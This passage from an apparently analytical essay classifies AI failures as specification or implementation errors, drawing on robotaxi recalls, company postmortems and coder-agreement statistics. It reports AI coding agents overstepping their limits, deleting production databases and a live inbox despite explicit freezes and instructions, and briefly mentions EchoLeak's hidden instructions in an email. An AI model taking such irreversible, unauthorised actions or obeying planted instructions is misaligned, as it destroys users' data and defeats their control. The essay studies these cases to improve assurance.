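That account is open to doubt because, according to PolitiFact, xAI had deliberately told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line closely resembles one of the retired ones. Blaming retired code is also less embarrassing for xAI than blaming a policy its owner had just advertised. If the output depended on both lines, xAI's current policy was partly to blame and this is a mixed case, so confidence in the classification is low.

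Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In an explanation quoted by Ezell and colleagues, xAI said a change to the system prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company called the change unauthorised. The failure would be a specification error if the person who wrote the instruction had the authority to set requirements, and closer to sabotage if not. It is also unclear from the quoted explanation whether the instruction told Grok to raise the subject unprompted or Grok applied it too widely, so the case is undetermined.

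### When the user writes part of the specification

Someone using an agent tells it how to do the job as well as what to do, whereas a robotaxi passenger chooses only the destination. The agent's specification therefore comes from both the developer and the user, and the coding rule has to include what each of them stated or plainly implied. An agent can fail because the user's request was vague or conflicted with the developer's instructions, or because the model didn't follow a clear request.

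Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for "a concise summary" with a request for a three-sentence summary, which sets a clear standard. If an agent causes harm by acting on a reasonable interpretation of a vague request, the failure counts as a specification error, even though the developer may have done nothing wrong. But if the developer had required the agent to ask for clarification, or to seek approval before doing anything irreversible, and the agent did not, then it failed to meet a requirement, however vague the user's request was.

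The assumptions behind a request can also be wrong. Fortune reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code to help update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the automation had wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material, instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev restored the data with help from the hosting company, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". This was probably a specification error, because the wrong information was a domain assumption. Confidence in this classification is low, because a more careful agent might have checked the live system first.

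When instructions conflict, the type of failure depends on whether the developer had decided which instruction should take priority. For example, a car dealer's chatbot might be instructed to act as a salesman, and a customer might ask it to research something unrelated. Some developers train models to follow an order of priority: the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any text the model finds in an email or on a web page. If a model breaks this order, the failure is a performance shortfall. If nobody had set an order, the conflict is a specification error, like the gap between Waymo's two rules about school buses.

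In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The request was clear and conflicted with nothing else, but the agent started deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the system condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory.

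OpenClaw did not do what its user had clearly asked, so this was an implementation error. Whether it was also a coding fault on the strict reading depends on whether ordinary code or the model itself did the condensing. The agent's explanation doesn't settle this. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", but the question had just reminded it of the instruction. Ezell and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes down before acting doesn't always match what drives its behaviour. An answer to a leading question afterwards is even weaker evidence.

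In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit also violated a clear requirement when it deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The Replit and OpenClaw failures count as implementation errors, with medium confidence, though one could object that an instruction alone was never an adequate safeguard and that the designers should have made deletion technically impossible. Both failures happened before October 2026, when, according to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs. A developer who now relies only on an instruction can hardly call the danger unforeseeable, so under the coding rule the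 missing technical block would be a gap in the specification, and new cases like Yue's would be mixed.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

The best-documented deletion involves a gap of this kind. In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit an obstacle during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It then deleted the production database and the backups stored with it, using a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", in a post quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

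Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token, a kind of digital key, on a developer's machine, and that the token worked for the whole account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company already gave anyone who deleted data through its website 48 hours to change their mind. But when a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the data immediately and permanently, because automated scripts had always relied on commands running at once. Railway recovered the data and has extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

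This is a mixed case. A task in the staging environment plainly implies leaving the production database alone, so the agent failed to meet a requirement. The loss also depended on a gap in Railway's specification, and Railway clearly knew of the hazard, since it had dealt with it on the website. Confidence is medium because this verdict treats the agent and the cloud service as one system. Judged separately, the agent's failure would be a performance shortfall and Railway's would be a specification error.

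Less technical sources give other causes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes a summary written by a language model. The summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task" and mentions neither the token nor the missing delay. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the agent's explanation that it had guessed instead of checking, and Crane's view that the loss came from "systemic failures". Someone classifying the incident from the OECD summary alone would have no reason to suspect a specification error.

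Some deletions are documented only in press reports. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped months of work in October 2026. Without the agent's instructions, we cannot tell whether the failure came from wrong requirements or faulty implementation.

### Verdicts and totals

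The table lists each failure separately, even where one postmortem covers several. Confidence has the same meaning as for the robotaxi recalls.

| Failure | Account from | Stated cause | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattery, 2025 | OpenAI | New reward signals weakened the main one | Performance shortfall | High |
| Degraded Claude answers, 2025 (three failures) | Anthropic | Three infrastructure bugs | Faults in code or configuration | High |
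| Grok on South Africa, 2025 | xAI | Unauthorised change to the system prompt | Undetermined | – |
| Grok praising Hitler, 2025 | xAI | Update restored retired instructions | Coding fault | Low |
| Claude Code default effort, 2026 | Anthropic | Wrong balance of speed and quality | Specification error | High |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, 2026 | Anthropic | Bug in clearing old reasoning | Coding fault | High |
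| Claude Code word limits, 2026 | Anthropic | Harmful line in the system prompt | Specification error | Medium |
| PocketOS deletion, 2026 | Railway | Agent found a token; no delay on deletion | Mixed case | Medium |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | User | Agent ignored a freeze | Implementation error | Medium |
| OpenClaw inbox, 2026 | User | Agent lost an instruction | Implementation error | Medium |
| Claude Code website deletion, 2026 | User | Setup mistake on a new laptop | Specification error | Low |
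| Copilot EchoLeak flaw, 2025 | Researchers and Microsoft | Hidden instructions in an email | Undetermined | – |
| TV show deletion, 2026 | Press | Unknown | Undetermined | – |

| Verdict | Ten failures in company postmortems | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | 2 (20%) | 3 (20%) |
| Implementation error | 6 (60%) | 8 (53%) |
| Mixed case | 1 (10%) | 1 (7%) |
| Undetermined | 1 (10%) | 3 (20%) |

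With so few cases, small decisions about counting and classification change the result. Counting Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs as one failure would raise the specification share in company postmortems from 20 to 25 percent (2 of 8). Treating reward signals as requirements would instead raise it to 30 percent (3 of 10), because the ChatGPT update would then count as a specification error.

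A bigger problem is that companies choose which failures to write up. Bugs suit postmortems because they have a start date and a fix, and nobody intended them. No company writes up the most ordinary kind of performance shortfall, a chatbot getting an answer wrong. Specification errors may go unexplained because the company doesn't see them as errors. Anthropic, for example, openly announced and defended its lower effort setting, and changed its mind only when users kept complaining.

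### "Specification issues" in teams of agents

A much larger count comes from test runs of systems in which several language-model agents divide up a job, for example with one designing a small program, another writing it and a third testing it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read more than 150 transcripts from five such systems and identified 14 types of failure, which they put into three groups. "Specification issues" made up 41.8 percent of the failures they recorded, poor coordination between agents 36.9 percent, and inadequate checking of the result 21.3 percent.

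That seems to make specification the largest cause, but the group contains five different things:

| Failure under "specification issues" | Share of all failures | Under the coding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already finished | 17.1% | Mostly implementation |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% | Implementation |
| Not knowing when to stop | 9.8% | Could be either |
| Losing the conversation history | 3.3% | Mostly implementation |
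| Disobeying the role specification | 0.5% | Implementation |

An agent that disobeys a specification has failed to meet a requirement. Only the failure to stop is an obvious candidate for a specification error, if nobody had told the agents when their work was done. A later version of the study, based on 1,642 runs, calls the group "system design issues" and puts its share at 44.2 percent, including 13.3 percentage points for disobeying a task or role specification.

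Cemri and colleagues group these failures together because, they argue, many of them come from how people design the team of agents, and better models alone won't fix them. They tried clearer role descriptions and a different structure, which improved results but left many failures. If an agent repeats its steps because its role description was unclear, the underlying error is in the specification. The labels record only what the agents did, so they don't show how often this happens.

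When three annotators first applied a draft of the list to five transcripts, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions until it reached 0.88. That figure measures how closely they agreed on what counts as, say, disobeying a task, not on why it happened.

The runs were also benchmark exercises, mostly in programming and mathematics, with models such as GPT-4o that are now far behind the best. A failure meant an unfinished task and harmed nobody. *ToMAS* (2026), a paper on how agents keep track of one another's knowledge, repeats the study's "specification" label without its definition. It cites the study as showing that most failures come from "specification and coordination defects" and not from weaknesses in the underlying models. In at least a quarter of the "specification" failures, the agents had disobeyed their instructions, but a reader of *ToMAS* could easily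 conclude that the instructions were bad.

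## What share of failures are specification errors, and how certain is it?

The share depends mostly on which records we count. Specification errors account for 5 to 26 percent of robotaxi recalls, 20 to 40 percent of the failures in language-model companies' postmortems, and at least three of the four machine-learning cases from audits, inquiries and tribunals. These ranges allow for mixed and undetermined cases but not for misclassified ones, and none of them applies to AI systems in general.

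### Cases without a verdict

In an invented example, a researcher classifies 40 incidents and finds 16 specification errors, 12 implementation errors and 12 undetermined cases. Leaving out the undetermined cases gives a specification share of 16 ÷ 28, or 57 percent. That figure is right for all 40 incidents only if the undetermined cases have the same share of specification errors as the rest. The share could be as low as 40 percent (16 ÷ 40) if none of the 12 is a specification error, or as high as 70 percent (28 ÷ 40) if all of them are.

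The range is 30 points wide because 30 percent of the incidents have no verdict. Collecting more incidents would not narrow the range if the same proportion still lacked a verdict. Economists call this partial identification, which means that the data and some credible assumptions limit the answer to a range rather than a single number. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises researchers who report a single number anyway, and blames "the lure of incredible certitude".

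A moderate assumption can narrow the range, though not to a single figure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes "bounded-variation" assumptions, which limit how far the missing cases may differ from the known ones. If the specification share among the 12 undetermined incidents is within 20 percentage points of the 57 percent among the known ones, the share for all 40 is between 51 and 63 percent.

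Someone then has to justify the 20 points, which would be hard with AI failures. An investigator can often recognise an implementation error because the system broke a plainly implied requirement, such as stopping for a closed gate. But to establish a specification error, the investigator has to know that the system met its requirements, which companies rarely publish. The undetermined cases may therefore include a higher share of specification errors than the rest.

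### Wrong verdicts

Some of the 28 verdicts may also be wrong. Two numbers describe how accurate a coder is. Sensitivity is the probability that the coder recognises a specification error as one. Specificity is the probability that the coder doesn't apply that label to a failure of some other kind. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how epidemiologists use these numbers to correct a count:

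true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the coder has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the observed 57 percent corresponds to a true share of (0.57 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.6, or 45 percent. If 45 of 100 failures are specification errors, the coder recognises 90 percent of them (about 40) and wrongly adds 30 percent of the other 55 (about 17), which gives the observed total of 57.

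If 45 percent of the 28 classified incidents are specification errors, the possible share among all 40 incidents drops from 40–70 percent to 32–62 percent. The low end assumes that none of the other 12 incidents are specification errors, and the high end assumes that all of them are.

The correction can also raise the estimate. A coder who relies on companies' own accounts may overlook requirements that the company never mentions, which lowers sensitivity. Hindsight bias would instead lower specificity, because the coder would see missing requirements where there were none. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the same 57 percent becomes 78 percent.

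The robotaxi recalls look more like the second situation. Only one of the 16 recalls with a verdict was coded as a specification error. A coder with a specificity of 0.7 would be expected to label about five of them specification errors even if there were none, so false alarms are probably not the main problem. If there were no false alarms and the coder recognised only half of the real specification errors, the true share would be 12.5 percent instead of 6.

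The corrected figure is only as reliable as the estimates that go into the formula. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 uninfected women. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

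Nobody has measured either number for the coding rule used here, so the formula can show how far off a share might be, but it can't correct the share.

### How often coders agree

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, while measuring agreement only requires a second coder. Cohen's kappa, mentioned earlier, has this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

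Suppose two coders classify 100 failures. They label the same 40 "specification" and the same 30 "implementation", so they agree on 70 percent. The first coder uses "specification" for a total of 60 failures and the second for 50. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50 percent. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) measured how well two pairs of inspectors agreed when sorting a program's defects by type, such as a missing check or a faulty interface. They treat agreement scores below 0.4 as inadequate and above 0.6 as good. One pair scored 0.66 and the other 0.82, but only about a quarter of the defects could be compared, because the inspectors often found different ones.

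Agreement can be much lower. In *Source Code Properties of Defective Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (2018), raters sorted about 2,000 code changes, mostly by type of defect, and their agreement was only 0.21 on one set and 0.23 on the other. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares native speakers' judgments of language-model answers with those of a fixed "inspector". Kappa was 0.93 for whether an answer was wrong but 0.09 for whether a particular breakdown in reasoning was the cause.

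People who classify incidents from public reports have similar trouble agreeing on causes. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Agreement between coders, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had failed, and the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional. For *FAIL* (2024), two analysts read news stories about software failures. Both analysts had noted only 58 percent of the software causes they eventually accepted, and 40 percent of the other causes.

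Better evidence may help people classify failures more consistently. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified 156 incidents from a live AI service, and a check of 31 of them found agreement with a kappa of 0.89. But they chose from only four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and model configuration failures. Those are probably easier to tell apart than a wrong requirement and a model that performs badly.

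A single kappa can overstate or understate how well labellers agree. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a response included protections against conflicts of interest, yet kappa was only 0.17, because such protections were so rare that chance agreement was already 96 percent. The same could happen when people label specification errors in robotaxi recalls. *Causality in Requirements Artifacts* (2021) recommends reporting the percentage of agreement alongside kappa.

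At the other extreme, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00, but for only 20 AI incidents. Two raters who disagree on one case in ten would still agree on all 20 about one time in eight.

Even real agreement between coders doesn't guarantee accuracy. If two coders are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often without being any more accurate. *What Output-Equivalence Oracles Miss* (2026), a study of bug fixes in quantum software, had people and language models classify the same 24 cases. Two passes by language models agreed more (0.92) than two people did (0.67), which the paper attributes to shared assumptions in the models.

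The evidence on how well language models classify the causes of failures is mixed. *AutoEmpirical* (2025) reports only 50 percent accuracy for detailed categories of software fault. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a panel of four newer models agreed with a human author's categories with a kappa of 0.80, but the comparison covered only 18 defects, so the true value could be from 0.56 to 1.

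Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that a model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.69 and 0.81 for the model and 0.56 and 0.68 between people. However, the model and the people judged whether an incident fitted a description, such as an injury involving an autonomous vehicle, not what caused it. None of these studies tested whether people or models can tell specification errors from implementation errors.

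### What counts as one failure

The choice of unit can affect the share of specification errors as much as the verdicts do. The only clear specification error among the 19 robotaxi recalls is Waymo's flood recall. It covers 3,791 of the 26,018 recalled vehicles, and the mixed and undetermined recalls cover another 15,914. Counting vehicles instead of recalls therefore changes the range for that share from 5–26 percent to 15–76 percent.

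Counting events has the opposite effect. The flood recall describes one incident, while Zoox's recall for crossing lane lines describes 62. Counting events also lets us classify events within a recall separately. Six of the 13 events in Waymo's construction-zone recall were performance shortfalls, although the recall as a whole is undetermined. If we count only people hurt, the flood recall adds nothing to the total because the car was empty.

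Entries in incident databases have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that each summarised a widespread problem. A similar search of the OECD's incident monitor found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general reports.

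Paeth and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database's editors have proposed grouping repeated failures as "variants" of one incident if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harms. Counting each distinct mistake once makes sense for someone studying how to find mistakes, since one correction should prevent all the repeats, but anyone studying which mistakes do the most damage should count the people harmed.

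Damage can also be measured by weighting failures by severity, but the result can depend on the weights. If each implementation error among the 28 invented incidents with verdicts does three times as much harm as each specification error, the specification share falls from 57 to 31 percent. If specification errors do three times as much harm, it rises to 80 percent. No agreed scale exists for setting these weights. Mylius rates severity in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but does not claim that a given rating means the same in each.

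Mixed cases also make the share uncertain, but less so. In the ten company postmortems, the specification share is 20 percent if the mixed case is kept separate, 25 percent if half of it counts as a specification error, and 30 percent if it counts fully as both kinds.

Many studies avoid the choice by recording only one cause. Jiao and colleagues record the one most directly linked to the harm. In one of their cases, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded this as a reliability failure. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded, but they did not count this missing safeguard. Under the coding rule, this would probably be a mixed case.

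### A range for each kind of record

The next table applies the method for missing verdicts to the cases in earlier sections. The lower end of each specification range counts only clear specification errors. The upper end adds all mixed and undetermined cases. In the fourth column, every low-confidence verdict also counts as undetermined.

| Records | Failures | Specification share | With low-confidence verdicts open | Implementation share, broad | Implementation share, strict |
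|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi recalls | 19 | 5–26% | 0–32% | 74–95% | 11–26% |
| Audits, inquiries and tribunals | 4 | 75–100% | 75–100% | 0–25% | 0–25% |
| Language-model companies' postmortems | 10 | 20–40% | 20–50% | 60–80% | 50–60% |
| Other accounts of language-model failures | 5 | 20–60% | 0–60% | 40–80% | 0–60% |

The choice between the broad and strict readings matters most for robotaxis, where identifiable faults in code or data account for as little as 11 percent of recalls. The strict column excludes the two mixed cases because neither involved an identified fault in code or data.

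The row for audits, inquiries and tribunals excludes Michigan's MiDAS and Idaho's budget formula because they did not count as machine learning. Including them would change the range for the share of specification errors to 67–83 percent (4 to 5 of 6). The table also leaves out recalls of AI medical devices, because the FDA's cause codes for 162 of them are compatible with almost any share of specification errors up to 73 percent.

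These ranges are still too narrow. Nobody has double-coded the verdicts, and some of those with medium confidence could be wrong too. If Epic's sepsis model was a performance shortfall, the lower end for audits, inquiries and tribunals falls to 50 percent. If the robotaxi companies had accepted a certain rate of wrong predictions, most of the recalls could become specification errors. The small size of the groups adds further uncertainty. Even if the ten postmortems were a random sample of failures, two specification errors among them would be consistent with a true share of about 6 to 51 percent.

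### Why one combined figure would mislead

Adding the two device recalls that were classified individually brings the number of machine-learning cases to 40. Seven are specification errors, 24 are implementation errors, two are mixed and seven are undetermined. The share of specification errors is therefore between 18 percent, counting only the first seven, and 40 percent, counting the mixed and undetermined cases as well.

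That range mostly reflects the fact that 19 of the 40 cases are robotaxi recalls. Together, the recalls and the four cases from audits, inquiries and tribunals contain four clear specification errors in 23 cases, or 17 percent. If there had been four recalls and 19 cases of the other kind, with the same share of specification errors in each group, the combined figure would have been 63 percent without any change in how AI systems fail.

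A larger collection would not solve this if some kinds of failure are less likely to get into it. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. Small differences at each filter multiply. Suppose half of all failures are specification errors, and each is 80 percent as likely as an implementation error to pass each filter. After six filters, a specification error is 26 percent as likely as an implementation error to appear in the database (0.8⁶), so specification errors make up 21 percent of the entries instead of 50. Audits could have the opposite bias, since researchers may choose to audit a system because they suspect its goal is wrong.

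A combined figure would not be meaningful, because nobody knows how many failures of each kind occur in the world, and we would need those numbers to weight the records.

### A study that would do better

A better study would start with a sampling frame, a list of all the failures from which researchers could draw cases at random. The frame would need a narrower scope than "all AI failures", such as every failure of an AI tool at a group of hospitals during one year. Researchers would have to compile it from error logs, complaints from staff and patients, and regular audits, because a system that meets a bad specification may never trigger an error. They would remove duplicates, sample each source separately and weight the results by source size.

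The coding manual would need the coding rule, a definition of a single failure, instructions for mixed cases, and examples close to each boundary, which a pilot could identify. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people classified 536 failures by teams of language-model agents and reached a kappa of only 0.57 for the exact set of categories. Much of the disagreement involved one category, for agents that repeated themselves or stalled, and the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. In this manual, the hardest boundary to define would probably be the one between a performance shortfall and a mistake that the requirements allowed.

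The pilot cases should not be used again to test the manual. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) compared a language model's labels with the researchers' own for 100 incidents. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers refined the model's instructions, but they measured it on the same 100 incidents, so the higher figure may not hold for new ones.

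Two people would then classify every failure without seeing each other's verdicts. To limit hindsight bias, they could first read only documents from before the failure and write down what the system had to do, and then learn what went wrong.

They would need engineering evidence: requirements, test results, logs and change histories. Companies may agree to share this only under strict confidentiality. Even limited access would help, because coders could classify some failures twice, first from public reports and then from the full records. Comparing the two classifications would give the sensitivity and specificity of coding from public reports, which researchers could use to correct counts from much larger databases. Measuring a specificity of about 0.7 to within 10 percentage points would take about 81 failures that were not specification errors. Edwards and colleagues caution that such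 measurements must also hold for the data being corrected, so figures from hospital software might not apply to chatbots.

Language models could help label the larger databases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to a language model's labels, using a smaller set of cases with known answers to measure the model's mistakes.

Estimating a share *p* with 95 percent confidence requires 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*² failures, where *m* is the margin of error. This number is highest when the share is 50 percent, at 97 failures for a margin of 10 points and 385 for a margin of 5. Mistakes in classifying the failures increase these numbers. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a 5-point margin requires 1,068 failures, even if we know both values exactly.

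The work would be slow. The two analysts for *FAIL* spent about 320 hours in total on 30 incidents and some related sorting of articles. At that rate, 385 failures would take one person about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. Engineering records also take longer to read than news stories.

If the budget is limited, better access to evidence is more useful than a larger sample. Suppose coders make no mistakes but cannot classify 30 percent of cases. A study of 550 failures would have 385 verdicts and a 5-point margin of error, but its final range would be about 37 points wide. With enough evidence to leave only 5 percent of cases unclassified, a study of 103 failures would have a range about 24 points wide.

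## Where should assurance effort go?

Assurance is all the work that gives people justified confidence in a system, including validation, verification and monitoring in use. An assurance budget should depend on what the next month of work would prevent, but a count of failures shows only which errors got through. Even if we knew the exact share of failures that come from wrong requirements, rather than the wide ranges estimated above, we still wouldn't know how to divide the money. In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson argues that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and concludes that the most effective way to make computer-controlled systems safe is to concentrate on the safety requirements. She may be right, but her conclusion doesn't follow from the share of accidents that requirements cause.

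### Harm removed per unit of effort

Suppose that specification errors cause 60 failures a year and implementation errors cause 40, and that a month of an engineer's time would prevent either 5 percent of the specification failures or 20 percent of the implementation failures. The engineer would then prevent 3 failures by working on the specification or 8 by working on the implementation. The month would be better spent on implementation errors because they are easier to remove, even though they cause fewer failures.

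Implementation should not get all the effort, because returns usually diminish. If each unit of effort removes the same percentage of the remaining failures, successive units spent on implementation prevent 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3 and 2.6 failures. By the sixth unit, specifications are the better choice, since a unit spent there still prevents 3. The best split of ten units is six for implementation and four for specifications.

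Economists call the general rule equal marginal returns. A fixed amount of effort removes the most harm when the last unit put into each activity removes the same amount of harm. If the amounts differ, moving effort to the activity that removes more would help. Because the rule concerns harm rather than the number of failures, severity can reverse which activity should get effort first. If each specification failure did three times as much damage as an implementation failure, the first unit of effort would remove 9 units of harm if put into specifications and 8 if put into implementation.

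These percentages are invented. A team could estimate its own by spending a few weeks on each activity and comparing the serious problems it finds, although it will probably find more in the first few weeks than later.

### Faults that never reach users

A count of failures in use also leaves out the faults that earlier checks removed. Suppose a new system starts with 50 specification faults and 200 implementation faults. Verification removes 90 percent of the implementation faults, leaving 20, and validation removes 20 percent of the specification faults, leaving 40. Specification faults now make up 67 percent of the total (40 of 60), up from 20 percent (50 of 250).

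It would be a mistake to cut verification after looking only at the 60 remaining faults. Dropping it would let another 180 faults through. Even if verification still removed 80 percent of implementation faults instead of 90, another 20 would get through, and validation would have to remove 60 percent of the specification faults to compensate.

Something similar has happened with real software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that its core code met a specification. The team found 16 bugs:

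| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unproved code that connects the core to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate | 0 |

The team searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. Unverified systems of the same type have many such bugs, so the proofs had probably worked. Someone who looked only at the 16 remaining bugs would wrongly conclude that the protocols had needed no attention.

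Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the shim's environment. One server was written as if a single network read would always return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. The proof was valid, but it depended on the shim to deliver complete requests. Under the coding rule, this is an implementation error because the shim did not do what the rest of the system required.

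One of the specification bugs was that the specification for a system called IronFleet did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch off the handling of duplicate requests, and the damaged program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap, and they added a comment to the code. Neither specification bug made the existing servers misbehave, but each would have let a faulty program pass verification.

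*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a compiler with a proof of correctness. None of the known problems were in the verified parts, and most were in the unverified last stage, which writes out the instructions for the processor.

Past success doesn't prove that more verification is worthwhile, because testing can be very valuable as a whole even if its last increment achieves little. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes aviation software's record as excellent, and many engineers credit its certification standard. That standard requires especially thorough test coverage for the most critical software. One study found no discernible difference in remaining defects between that software and software one level down, which doesn't need the extra coverage. In a survey, 71 percent of respondents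 said the extra coverage rarely or never revealed errors, and 75 percent called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive.

Where assurance effort should go next also depends on the kind of harm. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents which found that bugs accounted for only 3 percent of the failures caused by developers' mistakes. But it adds that the overwhelming majority of reported security vulnerabilities are in the implementation. A company worried about attackers should therefore divide its budget differently from one worried about accidents.

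### Why specifications may still deserve more

Verifying a program against its specification does not catch errors in the specification itself. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote together with proofs. In the code for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, one routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for larger ones. All the required proofs succeeded, and the mistake was found only when the program gave wrong answers in tests of the larger versions.

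In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) produced formal specifications for 500 real problems in open-source software and had Claude Opus 4.8 write the fixes. The model solved 85 percent of the problems without a formal specification and 95 percent with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, it did no better than without one. The paper reports that only 56 percent of the model's specifications passed an audit, but its breakdown by outcome implies that fewer than half did. The flawed specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

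Time spent on the specification can therefore make all later verification more useful. The example with 3 and 8 failures leaves out this effect, because it is based on the assumption that the two activities are independent.

Wrong requirements and coding bugs both affect every copy of a system, but a wrong requirement can remain after a complete rewrite, because the engineers who replace the code or retrain the model work from the same document. The care-management software that predicted cost, for example, would have ranked Black patients too low however well its makers rebuilt it to the same requirement.

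Specification work may also be neglected, and if so, a team could find many problems in its first few weeks of doing it. In interviews and a survey of 86 developers, Gao and colleagues found that most knew how AI can fail, but that their precautions were often inadequate early on, when they were preparing a project and choosing a model.

AI is reducing the effort that verification takes. *Specula* (2026) describes an automated system that found 249 bugs in 48 programs, 207 of them new. *FM-Agent* (2026) reports 522 new bugs in large systems. At first, this is a reason to do more checking, because the same effort removes more bugs. Once the checks have removed most of the bugs they can find, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the specifications.

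### Finding wrong requirements

The best-known method for finding missing safety requirements is Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods mostly ask which part might break. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen while every part works. Analysts go through four steps:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
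2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through missing feedback.

For the hospital alarm, the fourth step would include asking how the program detects that a nurse has responded. It never does, so this question leads directly to the problem of the empty desk at night.

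Google engineers describe a 2021 outage that the company could have anticipated by using STPA. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its share. It received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too low. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The program then applied the change, which caused a major outage. It had reacted to the wrong figure as its designers intended. The engineers say that STPA has since revealed similar problems in many Google systems, and that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios.

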